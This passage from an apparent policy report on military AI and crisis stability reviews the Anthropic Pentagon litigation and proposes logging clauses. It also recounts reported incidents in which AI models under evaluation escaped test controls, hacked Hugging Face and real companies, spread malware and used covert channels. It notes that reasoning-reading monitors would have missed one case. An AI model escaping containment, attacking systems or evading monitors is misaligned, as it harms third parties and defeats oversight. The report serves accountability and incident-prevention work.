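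The courts have split. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic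 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but the California ruling still blocks the wider ban on contractors doing business with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

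### How much restraint a company can build in

The California order describes three kinds of protection on commercial Claude models: a usage policy, live safeguards and training.

The usage policy is a promise by the customer. For military work the court called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is deployed. The live safeguards can sometimes block harmful activity on the commercial version. The equivalent on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If an officer used Claude Gov to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably learn of it through press reports.

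Training is the only restraint that stays with a model wherever it runs, because it can make the model itself refuse a request. This counted against Anthropic in the Washington case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The California order describes one such refusal, in which some of the US public health agency's prompts failed while it was using the ordinary commercial version.

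The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in part. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. An unexpected refusal could also cause a misperception. For example, if software that sorts radar tracks declined to classify one, a tired officer might take the blank for a warning. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned for permission. That would be little use to a commander with three minutes to decide. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

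A company can refuse to sell, and it can train a model to refuse. It cannot check whether a customer is obeying contract limits on a classified network, and it cannot stop the customer from switching to a competitor. The California order notes that OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes it riskier for companies to impose restrictions. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the law may now apply to domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A drone maker would have to consider that risk if it added a hold-fire rule on its own initiative, but not if the navy had ordered the rule.

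A Chinese official reading the case would learn not to rely on an American company's usage policy as a limit on American forces. The official would also learn from the order, though the Pentagon had not volunteered it, that a delivered Claude model does not change until a new one replaces it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before use. A model that stays fixed between replacements is well suited to attestation because its fingerprint would also stay the same. The case also shows how hard it will be to convince a rival, which could not test Claude as the Pentagon can. At the May hearing, one of the judges who later sided with the Pentagon called Claude "a fundamental black box".

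### AI agents that left their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that models under test in one of its evaluations had bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of the company's research network, communicated through unauthorised channels, and ran with reduced safeguards. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible for the incident.

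Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI issued a public notice 24 days after the alert.

The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. A contractor had built the tests, and a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.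 Another published malware in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

A fourth case came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found nothing else of similar severity. No human team could read 9.2 million transcripts, though using Claude to look for its own misconduct may be open to objection.

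The same accident can happen in government testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites a 4 August report by Britain's AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

### How a stray test could pass for a state attack

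The victims saw only intrusions. Anthropic's runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in some of them the models collected passwords and other credentials. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, which investigators often treat as a sign of a well-funded attacker. These models were apparently trying to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*), but a victim would have no reason to guess that.

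None of the published cases is known to have involved a foreign government's computers, and that may have been luck. If 1 in 1,000 of the 9,000 scanned targets had belonged to a rival government, the scan would have touched about nine of its systems. Governments routinely ignore scans, but a break-in at a power company during a crisis would be more alarming, especially if investigators traced it to an American firm that sells AI to the Pentagon. In the British case, investigators could have correctly traced the activity to a government body but misjudged that body's intention.

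The explanation would also have arrived late. Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on 23 July. It stopped its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. But the earliest of the three had happened in April, and the fourth in January. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. A government that noticed the April case at the time would have had almost three months to draw its own conclusions. The US–China incident channel did not exist in July, and it is still unclear whether it would carry a notice like this.

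The companies had unusually good records, including step-by-step transcripts of the models' actions and written reasoning, one of which Anthropic published. Researchers could also rerun a model from a chosen point with altered evidence, which accident investigators cannot do with a pilot. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had originally stopped by itself usually continued its attack in the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

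These experiments led Anthropic to change its account. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because the models' reasoning described the targets as simulated. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning also led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A log of an AI system's stated reasons is therefore weak evidence of why it acted. A government that had given a rival the July explanation would have had to correct it two months later.

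A rival would also have to decide whether the company was covering for its government. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks an intrusion is 90 per cent likely to be an American state operation and 10 per cent likely to be a stray test. The company can produce records that match the ministry's own logs after 80 per cent of real stray tests. If an intelligence service could arrange equally convincing records for only 5 per cent of its operations, matching records would raise the chance of a stray test to 64 per cent. If it could do so for 40 per cent, the chance would rise only to 18 per cent. These figures are invented, but 40 per cent may be closer to the truth than 5 now that software can write a plausible 34-hour transcript.

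Companies could make their records harder to fake by depositing a hash of all their test transcripts with an outside body every day. A proof that one transcript belonged to a set of 481 million would take 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. No AI company appears to do this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* promises more monitoring and a centralised process for handling incidents. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Such outside review is valuable to the public and to other companies, but Beijing would probably see it as one American organisation vouching for another.

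### Chinese firms that tracked American forces

Satellite firms can give a state evidence that its rival does not control. In the weeks before the war with Iran, MizarVision, a small company in Hangzhou, used AI to label American aircraft, ships and missile defences in satellite images. The labelled images spread on Chinese and Western social media and showed forces gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes pictures of about 11 F-22 fighters at Israel's Ovda air base, dated 27 February, the day before the American and Israeli attack began.

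Those pictures reduced misperception, in the sense that an Iranian official who saw them and expected an attack was right, but they probably calmed no one. Similar pictures of half-empty runways might have reassured a government that feared an attack nobody was planning. Outside observation corrects both unfounded fear and unfounded confidence, and it calms a crisis only when it shows that the threat is smaller than a government believed.

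American defence intelligence believed that Iran was also using MizarVision's images during the war to refine its targeting, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*, which relays an ABC News report. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms. The U.S. State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* accuses The Earth Eye of providing imagery to Iran, but accuses MizarVision only of publishing images. JNS's *Trump admin sanctions three Chinese firms providing satellite imagery* adds that the third firm, Chang Guang, allegedly collected images of American and allied sites at Iran's request. The United States thus penalised open publication much as it penalised private delivery to Iran.

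Some of the Chinese firms' claims were doubtful. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) reports that Jing'an Technology, also of Hangzhou, released what it called a recording of two American B-2 stealth bombers communicating, then deleted it. American officials doubted that the firm could intercept such signals. A government that believed the claim might conclude that the bombers were easy to track, and that misjudgement could start a war or lead to defeat. Analysts suggested that the firms were exaggerating, partly because the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had caught Beijing by surprise.

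Nobody outside China can say how independent these firms are. MizarVision is not part of the People's Liberation Army but holds a certificate that the army requires of its suppliers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Inquirer that the Chinese state can disclaim, credit or blame nominally private companies as it suits. Western firms are not neutral either. Vantor, an American imagery company, said that in conflicts it limits requests for pictures of areas where American and allied forces are operating. That protects troops, but a rival that relied on Vantor would see American and allied forces less clearly than their opponents.

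Delaying the release of pictures would remove some of the danger. A ship sailing at 20 knots can be 960 nautical miles away after two days, so a picture released 48 hours late is nearly useless for attacking it, though still useful for counting a fleet. The delay would not protect fixed targets such as a runway or a fuel depot. It would also hide whatever happened in the last two days before an attack, when the evidence matters most.

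### Reasons to rely on companies, and reasons for doubt

Companies have engineers and computing power that few foreign ministries have, and the search of 481 million transcripts and the reruns of the models required both. Companies can also admit mistakes faster than governments. Anthropic published its account a week after it began looking, whereas governments have kept records of military accidents secret for years.

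AI companies' products and contacts cross borders that diplomats find difficult. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform ran a Chinese AI model on its own machines to help it respond, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Shoker and colleagues also argue that performance and safety are separate lines of research, so competitors can share safety research without giving away performance research. This argument is stronger for tools that check a picture's origin than for weapons software.

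The doubts are serious because these companies sell to one side. Staff of both OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the 2023 proceedings, and American defence agencies were using Claude within about a year. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, and few suppliers would risk such losses to keep a promise that mainly reassures a foreign country.

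Secrecy laws limit what companies can say. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the American government can order a company to hand over data and forbid it from telling anyone. A company may also be lying about who owns it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, including Iran. Customers chose it partly because Switzerland was neutral.

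Companies also profit when armed forces use more AI, so they have reason to present a failure as fixable and to offer another product as the fix. Their measures are therefore most believable when the other side can check the result without trusting the company, which is possible with an open signature format but not with an assurance that a model is safe.

### Open standards, neutral hosts and contract terms

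With open standards, as with CATALINK's open-source design, rivals would not have to trust each other's products. Two navies could use the same message format for a lost drone without buying from the same supplier. Shoker and colleagues recommend open provenance standards for a more modest reason, which is to save small developers the cost of designing their own.

The workshop participants suggested a body for incident reports, similar to the national emergency teams that handle computer attacks. They noted that other industries protect sensitive reports by removing names, encrypting data and using trusted third parties. Possible hosts for joint exercises included the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. Beijing might accept the UN institute, but plainly not the NATO centre. Two working groups compared the body they wanted to the International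 Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison the proceedings describe as potentially problematic. The participants thought that access to shared data and testing facilities might persuade other states to join, but would not persuade the United States or China, which already have plenty of both.

Contracts may be the quickest lever. Hegseth's memorandum made "any lawful use" a required term in every new Pentagon AI contract with one document, and another document could require logs. American defence contractors must already report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. A similar clause for military AI could require the supplier to:

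- record the model version, the inputs and the orders that people gave;
- deposit a daily hash of those records outside the supplier's control;
- report any unplanned action outside the agreed area within a day;
- write each report so that the government can pass a short version to another state.

This is only a proposal. Claude Gov's risk scores show that a supplier can build a recorder into a classified system without being able to read what it records, which addresses one likely objection from the military. Such a clause would also spare suppliers the trouble Anthropic had, because a supplier would hardly be obstructing operations by including a restraint or recorder that the customer ordered.

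Two rivals could adopt matching clauses without a treaty, since each would change only its own purchasing rules. The People's Liberation Army also buys AI through written requests, many of them public, so an outsider might see the clause appear in them. The rival would still depend on the buying government to release a report when something went wrong. The contract would ensure that the report existed, that the rival could read its format, and that the supplier had not written it after the fact.
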